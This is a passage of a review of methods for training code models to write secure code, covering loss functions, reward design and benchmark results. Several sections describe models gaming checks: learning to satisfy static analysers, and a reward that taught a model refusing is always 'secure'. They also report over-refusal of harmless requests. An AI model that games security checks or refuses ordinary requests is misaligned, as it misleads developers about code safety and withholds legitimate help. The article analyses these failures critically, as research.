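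They also repeated the experiment in which Pearce and colleagues varied the task of removing an email address from all subscriptions. CodeGen's results fluctuated with the wording and the surrounding code, much as Copilot's had. With the secure prefix, all the generated programs were secure in every variation. The training data had more examples of SQL injection than of any other flaw, so this is close to a best case, but it shows that training can override an insecure example nearby in the file, which a comment stating that the code was secure did not do.

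SafeCoder, the method of He and colleagues, changes the model itself. It uses a masked likelihood loss on the repaired program and an unlikelihood loss on the vulnerable one:

```text
L_sec = − Σ m_t · log P(y_t | x, y_<t)         (repaired program)

L_vul = − Σ m_t · log (1 − P(y_t | x, y_<t))   (vulnerable program)
```

L_sec is the ordinary fine-tuning loss computed only on the changed tokens. L_vul is large when the model gives a vulnerable token a high probability. Suppose that after `WHERE name = ` the model gives `%s` a probability of 0.4 and the quotation mark that begins the pasted version 0.5. Then `%s` contributes 0.92 to L_sec, and the quotation mark contributes 0.69 to L_vul. If training moves the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.05, the contributions fall to 0.11 and 0.05. Both terms are useful because L_vul penalizes the vulnerable tokens without favoring a safe replacement. A model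 could lower L_vul by switching to a Python f-string, which pastes the name into the query just as dangerously, so L_sec is used to raise the probability of the repaired code.

In an even simpler example from the paper, the vulnerable program creates a 1,024-bit RSA key and the repaired program creates a 2,048-bit key, so the mask covers little more than the number. Chen and colleagues tested Codex for the same mistake of making the key too short.

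He and colleagues mixed these pairs and those from SVEN into a normal fine-tuning dataset 5 to 12 times as large. At each step, the training software draws an example at random and applies L_SFT to an ordinary example or L_sec + L_vul to a security pair. The ordinary examples maintain the model's other abilities. When He and Vechev had earlier fine-tuned a whole model on only their pairs, with a text label for secure or vulnerable, it lost its ability to write working code and became no more secure.

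Across 60 test tasks, StarCoder-1B wrote secure code 62.9% of the time after normal fine-tuning and 92.1% with SafeCoder. CodeLlama-7B went from 66.6% to 91.2%, while its first-attempt score on ordinary programming problems fell only from 36.8% to 35.9%. When the researchers removed one component at a time, StarCoder-1B's security rate fell to 79.9% without the masks and 87.0% without the unlikelihood loss. Phi-2, a general-purpose model, scored 90.9% with the full method, 80.3% without the masks and 79.0% without the unlikelihood loss. Much of the useful signal comes from the changed tokens, while the value of the vulnerable example varies more from model to model.

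Both papers measured security less strictly than the joint pass rate does. They discarded programs that did not compile, ran CodeQL on the rest, and tested functional correctness on a different set of problems. These are also the developers' own results, so independent re-tests are important.

Transfer to flaws outside the training data was the weakest point. On vulnerability types that SafeCoder's training had not covered, StarCoder-1B's secure rate fell from 61.4% to 57.4%, CodeLlama-7B and Phi-2 hardly changed, and only Mistral-7B improved noticeably, from 57.7% to 67.4%. SVEN raised the secure rate from 53.4% to 77.1% on four untrained types, but only from 49.1% to 57.3% on 13 others. Learning to prefer `%s` after `name = ` in an SQL query doesn't help a model choose a safe file path.

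### ProSec and preference learning

A dataset of other people's repairs may also not include the mistakes a particular model makes. ProSec instead looks for tasks on which the model writes vulnerable code, has the model repair that code, and trains it to prefer the repaired version.

Xu and colleagues found that only about 0.7% of a standard fine-tuning dataset triggered vulnerabilities, since many flaws need a particular setting. Cross-site scripting, for example, requires a web page. They therefore asked a general-purpose model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in what situations a given CWE type tends to occur in a given programming language. The model then rewrote ordinary tasks to fit those situations. One original task was to write a Java program that finds the first character in a string that does not repeat. The new task was to write a web application that displays that character along with the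 user's original input. A programmer who puts the input straight into the page creates a cross-site scripting flaw.

The result is a vulnerability-inducing prompt, an ordinary-looking task that models tend to answer with vulnerable code. The researchers told Claude not to name the flaw or ask for insecure code. They generated 10,000 tasks for each CWE type, grouped similar ones, and kept the 2,000 most varied, at a cost of about five dollars per type. For each combination of language and flaw, the new tasks produced an average of 309 vulnerable programs, compared with 12 for the original tasks.

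The target model, the one being trained, then answers each task several times. A static analyser picks out vulnerable answers, and the researchers return each one to the same model with a description of the flaw and a request to fix it. If the analyser finds no flaw in the new version, the vulnerable and repaired versions form a pair. Xu and colleagues observed that a model could often repair a flaw in its own code once told about it.

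They chose this over pairing a vulnerable answer with another that the analyser had passed, because code can pass by avoiding the problem. For example, a model asked to list the files in a directory may list a fixed example directory, which leaves no user input to attack and teaches nothing about handling it. Their illustration also shows another weakness, which is that a static analyser may not catch code that fails to run. The "secure" version passes a list to Python's `os.system`, which accepts only a string, so the program would stop with an error.

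To train on the pairs, ProSec uses a preference loss called SimPO, which compares two whole answers to the same task:

```text
L = − log σ( (β / |y_w|) · log P(y_w | x) − (β / |y_l|) · log P(y_l | x) − γ )
```

The preferred answer is y_w, the rejected one is y_l, and the vertical bars give their lengths in tokens. Dividing by length turns each log-probability into an average per token, so a long answer is not at a disadvantage. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. β sets how strongly differences between the two averages count, and γ is the margin by which the preferred answer should score higher. Xu and colleagues set β to 1.5 and γ to 0.5.

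Suppose the model gives the safe `find_user` an average log-probability of −0.5 per token and the vulnerable one −0.3, so it favours the vulnerable version. The expression inside σ is 1.5 × (−0.5 + 0.3) − 0.5 = −0.8, and the loss is 1.17. If training raises the safe version's average to −0.3 and lowers the vulnerable version's to −0.9, the expression becomes 0.4 and the loss falls to 0.51.

This loss has no mask, but comparing the two functions partly has the same effect. They begin with identical tokens, which contribute the same total log-probability to each. If the functions are about equally long, these contributions nearly cancel, so the difference comes mostly from the tokens after the functions diverge. However, the loss depends only on that difference, so training can reduce the loss by making both functions less likely, as long as the likelihood of the vulnerable one falls faster.

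Preference training can also teach a model to use security measures where they aren't needed. If a sanitizing function appears only in preferred answers, the model may add it everywhere, even to a program that only prints text on the programmer's screen. ProSec therefore includes pairs for ordinary tasks in which the preferred answer is an ordinary program and the rejected one is the security-hardened program. When Xu and colleagues kept only a tenth of these pairs, the vulnerable share of the model's code fell to about 6%, but its score on ordinary programming tasks fell to 15%. When they kept seven tenths, 26% of its code was vulnerable and it scored 45%.

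The main test used 694 tasks from Meta's CyberSecEval suite. Training on ProSec's data reduced the vulnerable share of generated code from 50.6% to 33.5% for Phi-3-mini and from 52.0% to 26.0% for CodeLlama-7B. Training the same models on SafeCoder's pairs instead reduced it only to 44.7% and 40.3%. ProSec's dataset is about seven times larger, but size explains only part of the difference. In a smaller comparison, training on a subset of ProSec no larger than SafeCoder's data left 28.9% of the code vulnerable, compared with 33.1% for SafeCoder's data and 25.0% for all of ProSec's. The choice of preference loss also mattered, as four losses applied to the same data left between 25% and 35% of the code vulnerable.

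The trained models' scores on ordinary tasks rose slightly, so the security training did not reduce their general skill. But the test judged security by static rules, and the researchers had selected the training answers with an analyser from earlier work on the same benchmark. Some of the security gain may therefore be skill at satisfying the rules. Vulnerability rates also remained high after training, at 44% for Phi-3-mini's C programs.

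Repairing code at the time of use is an alternative to training. When Xu and colleagues ran the analyser on answers from Phi-3-mini without ProSec training and let the model try again up to five times, 26.3% remained vulnerable, about the same as after ProSec training. With up to ten attempts, 19.4% did. Training avoids the delay and expense of the extra attempts, but on this evidence it does not make checking and retrying unnecessary.

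### SecPI and learning to reason about security

SecPI trains reasoning models, which write out their reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Wang and colleagues noticed that such models can often avoid vulnerabilities when told to look for them, but seldom look on their own. A general request for secure code was not enough. When they asked QwQ 32B to write a greeting for a web page securely, it removed spaces from the user's name but left the page open to cross-site scripting.

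SecPI starts with KodCode, a public collection of about 487,000 programming problems. Wang and colleagues took a tenth of it and had a language model pick out the problems whose solutions might contain a vulnerability. This produced 1,327 tasks, all in Python and mostly easy, without anyone having to find a historical repair or write a vulnerable example. The most common risks were uncontrolled recursion and unsafe file paths.

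The researchers then gave each task to a teacher, the stronger reasoning model DeepSeek R1, with added instructions to name the CWE types that might apply, write working code, and check that the code avoided those flaws. For `find_user`, such a trace would identify SQL injection as a risk because the name might come from an untrusted visitor, then choose a placeholder.

The last step removes the instruction and trains the student model, with the ordinary loss L_SFT, to produce the teacher's trace and code from the plain task alone. The student thus learns to look for vulnerabilities whenever it gets a coding task. Training on the trace also reduces the imbalance between tokens, without any mask. The security decision in a demonstration without a trace may depend on a single `%s` placeholder, whereas a trace also trains the model to predict many tokens about the risk and its remedy, which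 then make the placeholder more likely.

For a model with 32 billion parameters, the whole process cost less than 100 dollars, about half for generating the traces and half for training. The table shows each model's results with an ordinary prompt, before and after training. LiveCodeBench consists of competition-style programming problems and does not test security.

| Model | CWEval joint pass rate | CWEval security share | BaxBench joint pass rate | LiveCodeBench |
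|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B | 48.2% → 62.2% | 57.5% → 87.5% | 18.4% → 22.0% | 59.4% → 52.6% |
| Qwen 32B-D | 46.9% → 54.1% | 63.4% → 85.2% | 15.7% → 17.3% | 53.2% → 55.3% |
| Qwen 14B-D | 29.6% → 37.1% | 53.7% → 75.4% | 7.3% → 9.3% | 52.0% → 45.0% |
| Llama 70B-D | 40.8% → 49.2% | 60.9% → 79.8% | 8.1% → 10.1% | 53.8% → 55.3% |

QwQ 32B's security share on CWEval rose much more than its joint pass rate, which suggests that the trained model solved fewer tasks. If both rates cover the same attempts, they imply that its functional pass rate fell from about 84% to 71%. The model still produced more programs that were both correct and secure, because a much larger share of its working programs were secure.

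BaxBench shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. QwQ 32B's security share rose from 63.6% to 84.2%, but the model could seldom build a working backend, so there were few for the training to make secure. The "before" figures were measured after the model had been trained on BaxBench's format, so familiarity with the format does not explain the gain.

On LiveCodeBench, which tests general coding skill, QwQ 32B lost 6.8 points and Qwen 14B-D lost 7, while the other two models gained slightly. Wang and colleagues suggest that QwQ 32B got worse because its developers had built its reasoning skill through reinforcement learning, and later fine-tuning can damage skill built that way. Qwen 32B-D had learned from DeepSeek R1's outputs instead. That doesn't explain the loss in Qwen 14B-D, a smaller model made the same way as Qwen 32B-D. Each model attempted each problem once, so small changes may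 be noise, but a drop of 7 points is substantial for a coding assistant.

The comparison with prompting is a more serious challenge to the method. With the teacher's instruction in its prompt, the untrained QwQ 32B scored 60.7% on CWEval, only 1.5 points below the trained model, and its LiveCodeBench score did not fall. A company that runs the model could add that instruction to every request. Training did achieve a higher security share, 87.5% compared with 77.6% for prompting, and the instruction did not raise the joint pass rate on BaxBench. The case for training QwQ 32B therefore rests mainly on larger tasks and on how often working code is safe.

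Wang and colleagues trained only on Python tasks, but the joint pass rate on CWEval's tasks in other languages also rose, by 4.5 to 14 points. One BaxBench task was to write a logging service in Go that stores one entry per line of a file. The untrained model's code saved messages exactly as they arrived, so a visitor could forge an entry by including a line break. The trained model identified this risk, and its code rejected messages containing line breaks.

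To measure transfer between types of vulnerability, the researchers trained QwQ 32B only on injection flaws and tested it on memory flaws, then did the reverse. They report large improvements in both directions, which SafeCoder had not achieved. Transfer is plausible for a method that teaches a way of checking code rather than a set of repairs, but the size of the effect needs confirmation because the paper's numbers are inconsistent. Its table gives a joint pass rate of 73.3% and a security share of 51.3% for the memory flaws, which is impossible because the joint pass rate cannot exceed the security share. The paper also gives the gain in joint pass rate as 9.9 points in one place and 8.9 in another.

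### What imitation can and cannot do

Several of these results suggest that the training mostly draws out knowledge the models already have. SVEN changed CodeGen's behaviour with 803 pairs and a prefix a thousandth of the model's size, which is very little for teaching database security from scratch. ProSec depends on the target model's ability to repair its own code. The clearest evidence comes from a variation on SecPI in which QwQ 32B was trained on traces it had written itself under the special instruction. Its score on CWEval rose from 48.2% to 56.8%. The model was instructed to look for CWE types but not told which ones applied, so it had to rely on its own knowledge of particular flaws.

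Another variation shows that learning to look for security flaws is an important part of the training. Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek R1 apply the security instruction to realistic tasks that the filter had judged irrelevant to security. Training on the results still raised the joint pass rate to 55.8%, whereas using competition problems lowered it to 45.9%. R1's traces also made worse training material when the instruction listed the exact flaws to avoid, because R1 treated the list as a requirement and skipped the search. The student needs to learn that search too, since nobody supplies such a list when the model is in use.

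A stronger teacher also helps. Training on DeepSeek R1's traces raised QwQ 32B's joint pass rate to 62.2%, higher than training on its own traces did, while traces from the weaker Qwen 32B-D did not improve the rate. Some of the gain may therefore come from new knowledge or better reasoning in the teacher's traces. But the student also learns the teacher's mistakes. Wang and colleagues used one trace per task and left rejection sampling, which keeps only answers that pass a check, to future work.

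Their own example of a successful result shows why such a check would be useful. The task was to write a C function that reads a file only from a given directory. The trained model's code resolves the full path and confirms that it begins with the directory's path. But `/data-private` also begins with `/data`, so if an attacker can place a link in `/data` that points to a file in `/data-private`, the function will return that file. The code is much better than the untrained model's version, which has no check, and it looks careful enough to pass a quick review.

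Ordinary fine-tuning would not correct this mistake, because L_SFT trains the model to predict the next token only after the demonstrator's tokens, not after its own. A dataset of clean parameterised queries may not contain a query that starts by pasting in the name, and the model has not been trained to recover if it starts one that way. Training also doesn't test the model's programs against attacks, so it doesn't penalise a subtly wrong defence.

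ProSec partly fixes this, since both the vulnerable and the repaired program come from the model itself. But it collects them only once, before preference training. As the model changes, it stops making some of those mistakes and may start making others that the dataset has no pairs for. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest collecting new attempts during training and scoring them with an analyser and a compiler, which would turn the method into reinforcement learning.

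## From demonstrations to reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning keeps collecting a model's mistakes as the model changes. In each round, the current model makes new attempts, called rollouts, at its tasks, and training strengthens the ones that score well. If the model stops pasting names into queries but starts writing path checks that let `/data-private` through, the new mistake appears in its rollouts, where a good enough test can penalise it.

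### Why demonstrations come first

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that appears in the rollouts, and demonstrations help by making secure code appear more often. Suppose a model writes the parameterised `find_user` once in 1,000 attempts, and the training software samples eight rollouts per task. The chance that at least one of them is secure is 1 − 0.999⁸, or 0.8%. If demonstrations first raise the model's secure rate to 30%, that chance becomes 94%.

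Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025) report in *PurpCode* that reinforcement learning without demonstrations was ineffective in a preliminary experiment, though they give no figures. They attribute the failure to the base model's inability to produce good reasoning about security. In *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards*, Quan, Li and colleagues (2026) raised a 7-billion-parameter model's joint pass rate on CWEval's C and C++ tasks from 28.9% to 38.5% with their full method, and to 34.6% without the demonstrations. Demonstrations matter most on tasks where the model almost never succeeds. This model already solved more than a quarter of the tasks securely, so reinforcement learning had secure solutions to reward from the start.

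A task is equally uninformative when every rollout is secure, and this becomes a serious obstacle as failures become rare. Liu and colleagues therefore excluded first-stage tasks from reinforcement learning if their model already passed them more than 70% of the time.

### How GRPO turns scores into an update

Most recent work on security uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that DeepSeek developed for training models on mathematics. For each task x, the training software samples a group of G rollouts from the current model and gives each a reward r. It then computes how far each reward lies above or below the group's average, measured in standard deviations. This number is the rollout's advantage, A:

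```text
A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

ρ_i,t = P_new(y_i,t | x, y_i,<t) / P_old(y_i,t | x, y_i,<t)

J = average over all i and t of  min( ρ_i,t · A_i , clip(ρ_i,t, 0.8, 1.28) · A_i )
```

Training adjusts the model to increase J. The ratio ρ is a token's probability under the adjusted model divided by its probability when the model wrote the rollout. J grows as the rollout's tokens become more probable if A is positive, or less probable if A is negative. The clip restricts how much one round can change the model. The limits shown are those of SecureVibe, discussed below. For example, if `%s` had a probability of 0.4 and its rollout has a positive advantage, raising the probability above 0.512 does not increase J further.

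SecureVibe gives a reward of 1 to a program that passes both its functional and its security tests, 0.5 to one that works but is insecure, and −0.5 to one that doesn't work, even if no attack succeeds against it. The empty `find_user` therefore earns −0.5. A submission that is invalid or can't be applied to the project scores lower still. Here is a possible group of eight rollouts:

| Result | Rollouts | Reward | Advantage |
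|---|---|---|---|
| Does not work | 2 | −0.5 | −1.61 |
| Works, insecure | 4 | 0.5 | +0.23 |
| Works, secure | 2 | 1 | +1.15 |

The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.545. The insecure programs, which allow SQL injection, score above the mean, so training on this group makes them more probable too.

This happens whenever the group's mean reward is below 0.5. A secure program's reward is 0.5 above that threshold and a broken program's is 1 below it, so insecure working code is reinforced when the group has fewer than twice as many secure programs as broken ones. Secure programs are still reinforced more strongly, so the share of working programs that are secure should rise, but the number of vulnerable ones can rise too. Once the model stops writing broken code, the advantage of insecure programs becomes negative. In a group of four insecure and four secure programs, the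 advantage is −1 for each insecure program and +1 for each secure one.

A developer could avoid this by giving 1 for code that is both correct and secure and 0 for everything else. The same eight rollouts would then have advantages of +1.73 for the secure programs and −0.58 for all the others. But the model would learn nothing from a group with no secure program, whereas SecureVibe's reward would still favor working code over broken code. In a group of four broken programs and four working but vulnerable ones, SecureVibe's reward gives the vulnerable ones an advantage of +1.

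### PurpCode

Liu and colleagues at the University of Illinois developed PurpCode while competing in Amazon's 2025 Nova AI Challenge, in which university teams attacked code models that other university teams had trained. They won on the defending side. PurpCode aims to train a model to write secure code when someone makes an ordinary request and to refuse to help with cyberattacks. These aims can conflict, because a model that refuses every request never writes vulnerable code but also fails to help with ordinary requests.

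To find tasks that would expose the model's weaknesses, the researchers collected about 92,000 pieces of code and kept the 7,288 in which a static analyser confirmed a flaw, covering 90 CWE types. Where public code had few violations of a rule, DeepSeek R1 wrote programs that broke it. R1 then turned the flawed code into 69,000 vulnerability-inducing prompts. Some are innocent requests, some supply a harmless beginning whose natural continuation is risky, and some ask the model to extend code that is already vulnerable. A few come close to asking for the flaw directly, such as a request to write a cloud account's access key to a log.

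The first training stage, which Liu and colleagues call rule learning, is supervised fine-tuning. For each prompt, the researchers give the model safety guidelines and an explanation of the flaws that the prompt tends to cause, with good and bad examples. If the prompt asks for code to load a YAML file, the model's analysis should mention improper input validation and choose `yaml.safe_load` over `yaml.load`. The researchers sample eight answers from the model, discard those that fail automatic checks, and fine-tune the model on one that passed. The fine-tuning prompt omits the detailed explanation and includes only a short reminder of the guidelines. SecPI also removes its instruction before training, but it uses a stronger teacher and does not check the traces.

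The second stage is GRPO on about 143,000 tasks, with a reward that depends on the type of task. An answer to an ordinary programming task earns 1 if its code passes functional tests. A language model judges answers to requests for help with attacks and to questions about basic security knowledge. On the vulnerability-inducing prompts, an answer with code earns 1 if Amazon's CodeGuru analyser finds no problem of medium or higher severity and 0 if it finds one. The answer earns 0.8 if the model refuses and writes no code.

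The reward of 0.8 for refusing is a compromise. When the researchers used a plain reward of 0 or 1, the model learned that writing no code is always "secure". They couldn't set the reward for refusing to 0 either, since some requests deserve a refusal. But a reward of 0.8 can strongly reinforce refusing. In a group with four vulnerable programs, two refusals and two secure programs, the advantages would be −0.99, +0.77 and +1.21 respectively. The rest of the training mixture counteracts this, because about 40% of the tasks are ordinary programming or security questions, where a refusal earns nothing.

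Liu and colleagues also reduced the time spent on groups in which all rollouts score the same. An earlier method, DAPO, samples new tasks until it has enough useful groups, then discards any surplus. PurpCode instead sets the number of tasks to sample based on the share of useful groups in the previous round. If the trainers want 100 useful groups and half were useful last time, it samples 200 tasks and trains on every useful group. A training step took 611 seconds, compared with 694 for DAPO, which also discarded 15% of the useful groups.

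The table shows percentages at each training stage for PurpCode-32B, which was trained from Qwen2.5-32B. The first three rows give the share of answers in which an analyser found no vulnerability, and the fourth gives the joint pass rate.

| Test | Original model | After demonstrations | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberSecEval, secure code | 64.8 | 68.5 | 80.8 |
| CodeLMSec, secure code | 29.2 | 71.4 | 94.8 |
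| Attacks by rival teams, secure code | 45.8 | 63.2 | 77.6 |
| CWEval Python, joint pass rate | 40.0 | 40.0 | 48.0 |
| CyberSecEval, harmless requests answered | 84.4 | 62.5 | 92.7 |
| XSCode, answered with secure code | 86.6 | 84.6 | 93.5 |
| HumanEval+, programming | 83.5 | 81.1 | 83.5 |
| MBPP+, programming | 75.1 | 74.9 | 74.1 |

The analysers found far fewer flaws after each stage. CodeGuru scored the CyberSecEval answers and also supplied the training reward, so the gain in that row could partly come from the model learning to avoid what CodeGuru detects. But CodeLMSec uses CodeQL, and the gain there was even larger. The security training was all in Python, yet answers in other languages improved too. The share of Java answers without a detected flaw rose from 48.5% to 83.0%, although for C it rose only from 56.4% to 66.1%.

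The model did much less well on CWEval, the only test in the table that requires the same program to work and to be secure. The CWEval scores are all multiples of 4 points, which suggests about 25 tasks, so the gain from 40% to 48% amounts to two more tasks solved. In a smaller experiment with a 14-billion-parameter model, demonstrations raised the score from 48% to 52% and reinforcement learning added nothing. These results are roughly what one would expect, because no training task rewards a program for both working and being secure. On security tasks, PurpCode checks the code for flaws without running it, and on programming tasks it runs the code without checking for flaws.

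The over-refusal tests show a clearer benefit from reinforcement learning. CyberSecEval includes 750 harmless requests that could be mistaken for part of an attack. After the demonstrations, the 32-billion-parameter model refused more of them, and its share of appropriate answers fell from 84.4% to 62.5%. Reinforcement learning raised the figure to 92.7%, close to OpenAI's o4-mini at 92.5% and somewhat below Claude Sonnet 4 at 96.1%. The drop did not occur in the 14-billion-parameter model, so demonstrations do not always cause one.

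Liu and colleagues wrote the other test, XSCode, themselves. Six graduate students selected 589 short programming requests that contain security terms but have no harmful purpose. An answer counts only if CodeGuru finds it secure. PurpCode-32B scored 93.5%, the highest of the models they compared, which suggests that its security does not come from refusing requests.

The attacks by rival teams were 1,000 conversations from the challenge's final tournament, designed to defeat an 8-billion-parameter version of PurpCode. PurpCode-32B avoided detectable flaws in 77.6% of them, compared with 57.3% for Sonnet 4. An attacker who could steer the conversation would therefore still get vulnerable code from PurpCode-32B more than a fifth of the time.

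### SecureVibe

SecureVibe (September 2026) trains coding agents on tasks in which the same program must pass both kinds of test. Its design started from a comparison in which Qwen 3.5 35B planned and tested for hidden security requirements much less often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

In that comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol itself labelled the recorded sessions. An agent counted as planning only if it named a specific risk and said what it would do about it, and as testing only if it wrote or ran a check for a particular flaw. Across GPT-5.6 Sol's 166 working solutions, only activity aimed at the relevant flaw correlated positively with passing the security test. Adding any protection at all had a correlation of −0.12 with passing, which is indistinguishable from zero, and running any security test had a correlation of −0.19. Extra testing probably doesn't cause failures, since agents may test more on difficult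 tasks. But a developer who rewarded security activity in general could easily get more of it without getting more secure code.

The researchers therefore wrote four kinds of demonstration task:

- In ordinary coding, the agent implements a feature with only a general reminder to follow good security practice.
- In security-focused coding, it is also told which vulnerability types to avoid.
- In security planning, it gets a feature request and a list of CWE types, and picks out the few that the feature could directly cause.
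- In security testing, it is told the flaw and writes a test for it.

MiniMax M2.7, an open-weight model with 230 billion parameters, attempted each task 20 times. The researchers kept coding sessions only if the result was correct and secure, plans only if they named the right flaw, and tests only if they distinguished a vulnerable version of the program from a repaired one. For `find_user`, they would discard a test that looks up Alice but keep one that tries `' OR '1'='1`. They then fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 35B on the outputs they kept.

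The tasks came from two sets. AutoBaxBench consists of automatically generated web backends in the style of BaxBench. The researchers built PatchEval-Gen by applying the SusVibes procedure to another collection of vulnerability fixes, and its tasks require an agent to add a feature to an existing project. The table shows averages over three runs.

| Training of Qwen 3.5 35B | AutoBaxBench functional | AutoBaxBench joint | AutoBaxBench security share | PatchEval-Gen functional | PatchEval-Gen joint | PatchEval-Gen security share |
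|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.7% | 18.5% | 55% | 58.3% | 13.3% | 23% |
| Security-only demonstrations | 48.1% | 27.9% | 58% | 62.0% | 9.3% | 15% |
| All four tasks | 47.7% | 32.2% | 68% | 62.0% | 12.7% | 20% |
| All four, then reinforcement learning | 51.0% | 33.9% | 67% | 60.7% | 14.0% | 23% |
| All four, then hints | 46.8% | 32.9% | 70% | 60.0% | 15.3% | 26% |

Demonstrations of secure coding without the planning and testing tasks did not reliably improve security. On PatchEval-Gen, they helped the model finish more features but lowered the joint pass rate from 13.3% to 9.3%. A model can copy a finished secure program without learning to notice security risks. Adding the planning and testing tasks reversed most of this drop and clearly improved results on AutoBaxBench.

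The choice of demonstrations also mattered more than the reinforcement learning that followed. On AutoBaxBench, demonstrations of the four tasks raised the joint pass rate by 13.7 points, and reinforcement learning added another 1.7. When the researchers applied reinforcement learning after the security-only demonstrations instead, the model reached 28.3%, still below the score from the four tasks alone. These figures may overstate the benefit of reinforcement learning. The paper describes the scored tasks as held out, but their numbers match those of the tasks used for reinforcement learning, so the model seems to have trained on them.

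The security share did not rise during reinforcement learning on AutoBaxBench, where nearly all of the gain came from writing more working programs. The reward may be partly responsible. After the demonstrations, about 52% of the model's programs were broken and 32% were secure. A group with those proportions has far fewer than two secure programs for each broken one, so insecure working code gets a positive advantage. This explanation is a guess, because individual groups will differ from the average and the researchers did not test another reward.

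### Learning from hints

On many PatchEval-Gen tasks, the agent rarely succeeded. Only about 15% of its rollouts passed both kinds of test, compared with about 30% on AutoBaxBench. SecureVibe's alternative to plain reinforcement learning is meant for tasks that the agent rarely solves.

The student model attempts the task, and a teacher that is also given hints about the hidden security requirement computes token probabilities for the student's own rollout. Training moves the student's predictions towards the teacher's while still using the reward from the tests. Suppose the student has written `WHERE name = ` and gives `%s` a probability of 0.4. With a hint about SQL injection, the teacher might give it 0.9, so training raises the student's probability of `%s` at that point. This can happen even if all eight rollouts were insecure. The student is never given the hints, so it has to learn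 to write secure code without them.

GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the hints at four levels of detail. The least detailed names the CWE type, the second adds the property that must hold, and the third adds a way to verify it. The most detailed gives concrete inputs and the correct response to them, such as an injection string and an empty result. Naming the type barely improved security, as *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* had also found, while the most detailed hint helped considerably more. The agent evidently knows that SQL injection exists but has difficulty working out what an attacker would type into a particular function.

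Hints gave the best result on PatchEval-Gen, although the gain over the untrained model was only 2 points on 100 tasks. Differences between types of flaw fit the researchers' explanation. During reinforcement learning, no rollout succeeded on tasks about unrestricted file uploads, so there was nothing to reinforce. The hint-trained model improved on these tasks, perhaps because it had received detailed hints about unsafe file paths, a closely related flaw. For SQL injection and cross-site scripting, where successful rollouts were more common, reinforcement learning worked better.

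BaxBench and SusVibes are cleaner tests because the researchers trained on neither. On BaxBench, SecureVibe raised the joint pass rate by up to 6.9 points, and reinforcement learning did better than hints. The functional pass rate rose from 32.9% to 36.5% with demonstrations and to 41.1% with reinforcement learning, so here the second stage contributed at least as much as the first. On SusVibes, hints did best.

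The most interesting gains were on types of flaw that had not appeared in training. In SusVibes, 78 tasks involve at least one of these types. The original model solved 6 of them securely. Training on demonstrations raised this to 10, reinforcement learning to 12, and hints to 15. Half of the hint-trained model's 30 working solutions were secure, compared with 6 of the original model's 16. On 140 BaxBench tasks about log injection, resource exhaustion and file uploads, secure solutions rose from 15 to 25 with reinforcement learning but only to 19 with hints. SafeCoder's training had helped little with new types of flaw. The SecureVibe results support the idea that practice in finding dangers transfers better than practice in copying repairs, though even the best model failed to solve about four fifths of the 78 SusVibes tasks securely.

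The security training did not reduce general coding skill. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from Python projects, Qwen 3.5 35B's score rose from 60.9% to 65.0% after demonstrations, and was 63.4% after reinforcement learning and 64.7% after hints.

### Assigning blame within a program

GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. If a secure `find_user` has an advantage of +1.15, the placeholder and the cursor's name both get +1.15. Over many rollouts, the effect on cursor names can average out, because they vary independently of security while placeholders don't. But in a program of several hundred lines, one careless line can make the whole rollout insecure, and training then discourages all the good lines around it. A mask like SafeCoder's can't help, because a fresh rollout has no repaired version to compare it with.

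SRCode, the method of Quan and colleagues, asks a teacher model to read each rollout and mark the tokens that implement a protection. The teacher also looks for vulnerabilities and sets a penalty according to their number and severity. Each token's reward is then:

```text
r(t) = r_orig(t) + r⁺(t) + r⁻(t)

r⁺(t) = α if the teacher marked token t as protective, otherwise 0

r⁻(t) = r_global / L if the program is vulnerable, otherwise 0
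```

Here r_orig comes from an ordinary reward model, α is a fixed bonus, r_global is the negative total penalty and L is the program's length in tokens. SRCode gives the bonus to the particular tokens where the model did well but spreads the penalty evenly over the whole program, so the reward does not directly show where the model went wrong.

The learning algorithm can locate some of the blame by itself. Quan and colleagues use PPO, an older algorithm than GRPO. Instead of comparing a rollout with its group, PPO trains a second network, the value network, to predict at each point how much reward is still to come. A token gets credit or blame for the difference between what the network expected before it and what followed:

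```text
δ(t) = r(t) + γ · V(after t) − V(before t)
```

V is the prediction, and γ can reduce the weight of later rewards. In an invented example that ignores r_orig, the total penalty is −2, the program is 40 tokens long, the bonus is 0.5 and γ is 1. After `WHERE name = `, the network predicts 0 because safe and unsafe continuations balance out. If the model writes `%s`, it receives the bonus and δ is +0.5. If it writes the quotation mark that begins the pasted version, it loses 0.05 immediately and the network predicts a further loss of 0.8 over the remaining 16 tokens. δ is therefore −0.85, which assigns most of the blame to the quotation mark. The advantage also includes the δ values of later tokens, with less weight on distant ones. This method requires a value network that can recognise a vulnerability as it begins.

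Quan and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to find and repair vulnerabilities in C and C++ code, then used reinforcement learning to train it to write secure code. They also tested the method with parts removed in turn. The CWEval column gives the joint pass rate on C and C++ tasks, and the other columns give the share of code judged secure.

| Training | CWEval | CodeLMSec | CyberSecEval |
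|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 75.9% | 61.9% |
| Demonstrations only | 32.7% | 85.9% | 68.8% |
| PPO only, no token rewards | 26.9% | 84.5% | 65.8% |
| Demonstrations and PPO, no token rewards | 30.8% | 83.9% | 66.8% |
| PPO with token rewards, no demonstrations | 34.6% | 86.7% | 67.3% |
| Full method | 38.5% | 88.7% | 74.8% |

Reinforcement learning with token rewards did better than demonstrations alone on all three tests, but without those rewards it did slightly worse on all three. The CWEval differences are small in absolute terms. The scores differ by multiples of about 1.9 points, which suggests 52 tasks. On that count, the full method solved 20, demonstrations alone 17, and demonstrations with plain PPO 16.

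The comparison also changes two things at once. When the researchers removed the token rewards, they apparently removed the teacher's penalty for vulnerable programs as well, leaving only the general reward model. Quan and colleagues attribute plain PPO's poor result to its lack of an explicit safety objective. The experiment therefore shows that the teacher's security feedback helps, but not that the feedback has to be attached to particular tokens. To show that, they would need to give the same total reward to the whole program and see whether the gain disappears. SRCode did not reduce the model's scores on two general programming tests, and one score rose from 65.9% to 69.5%.

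### What frontier developers disclose

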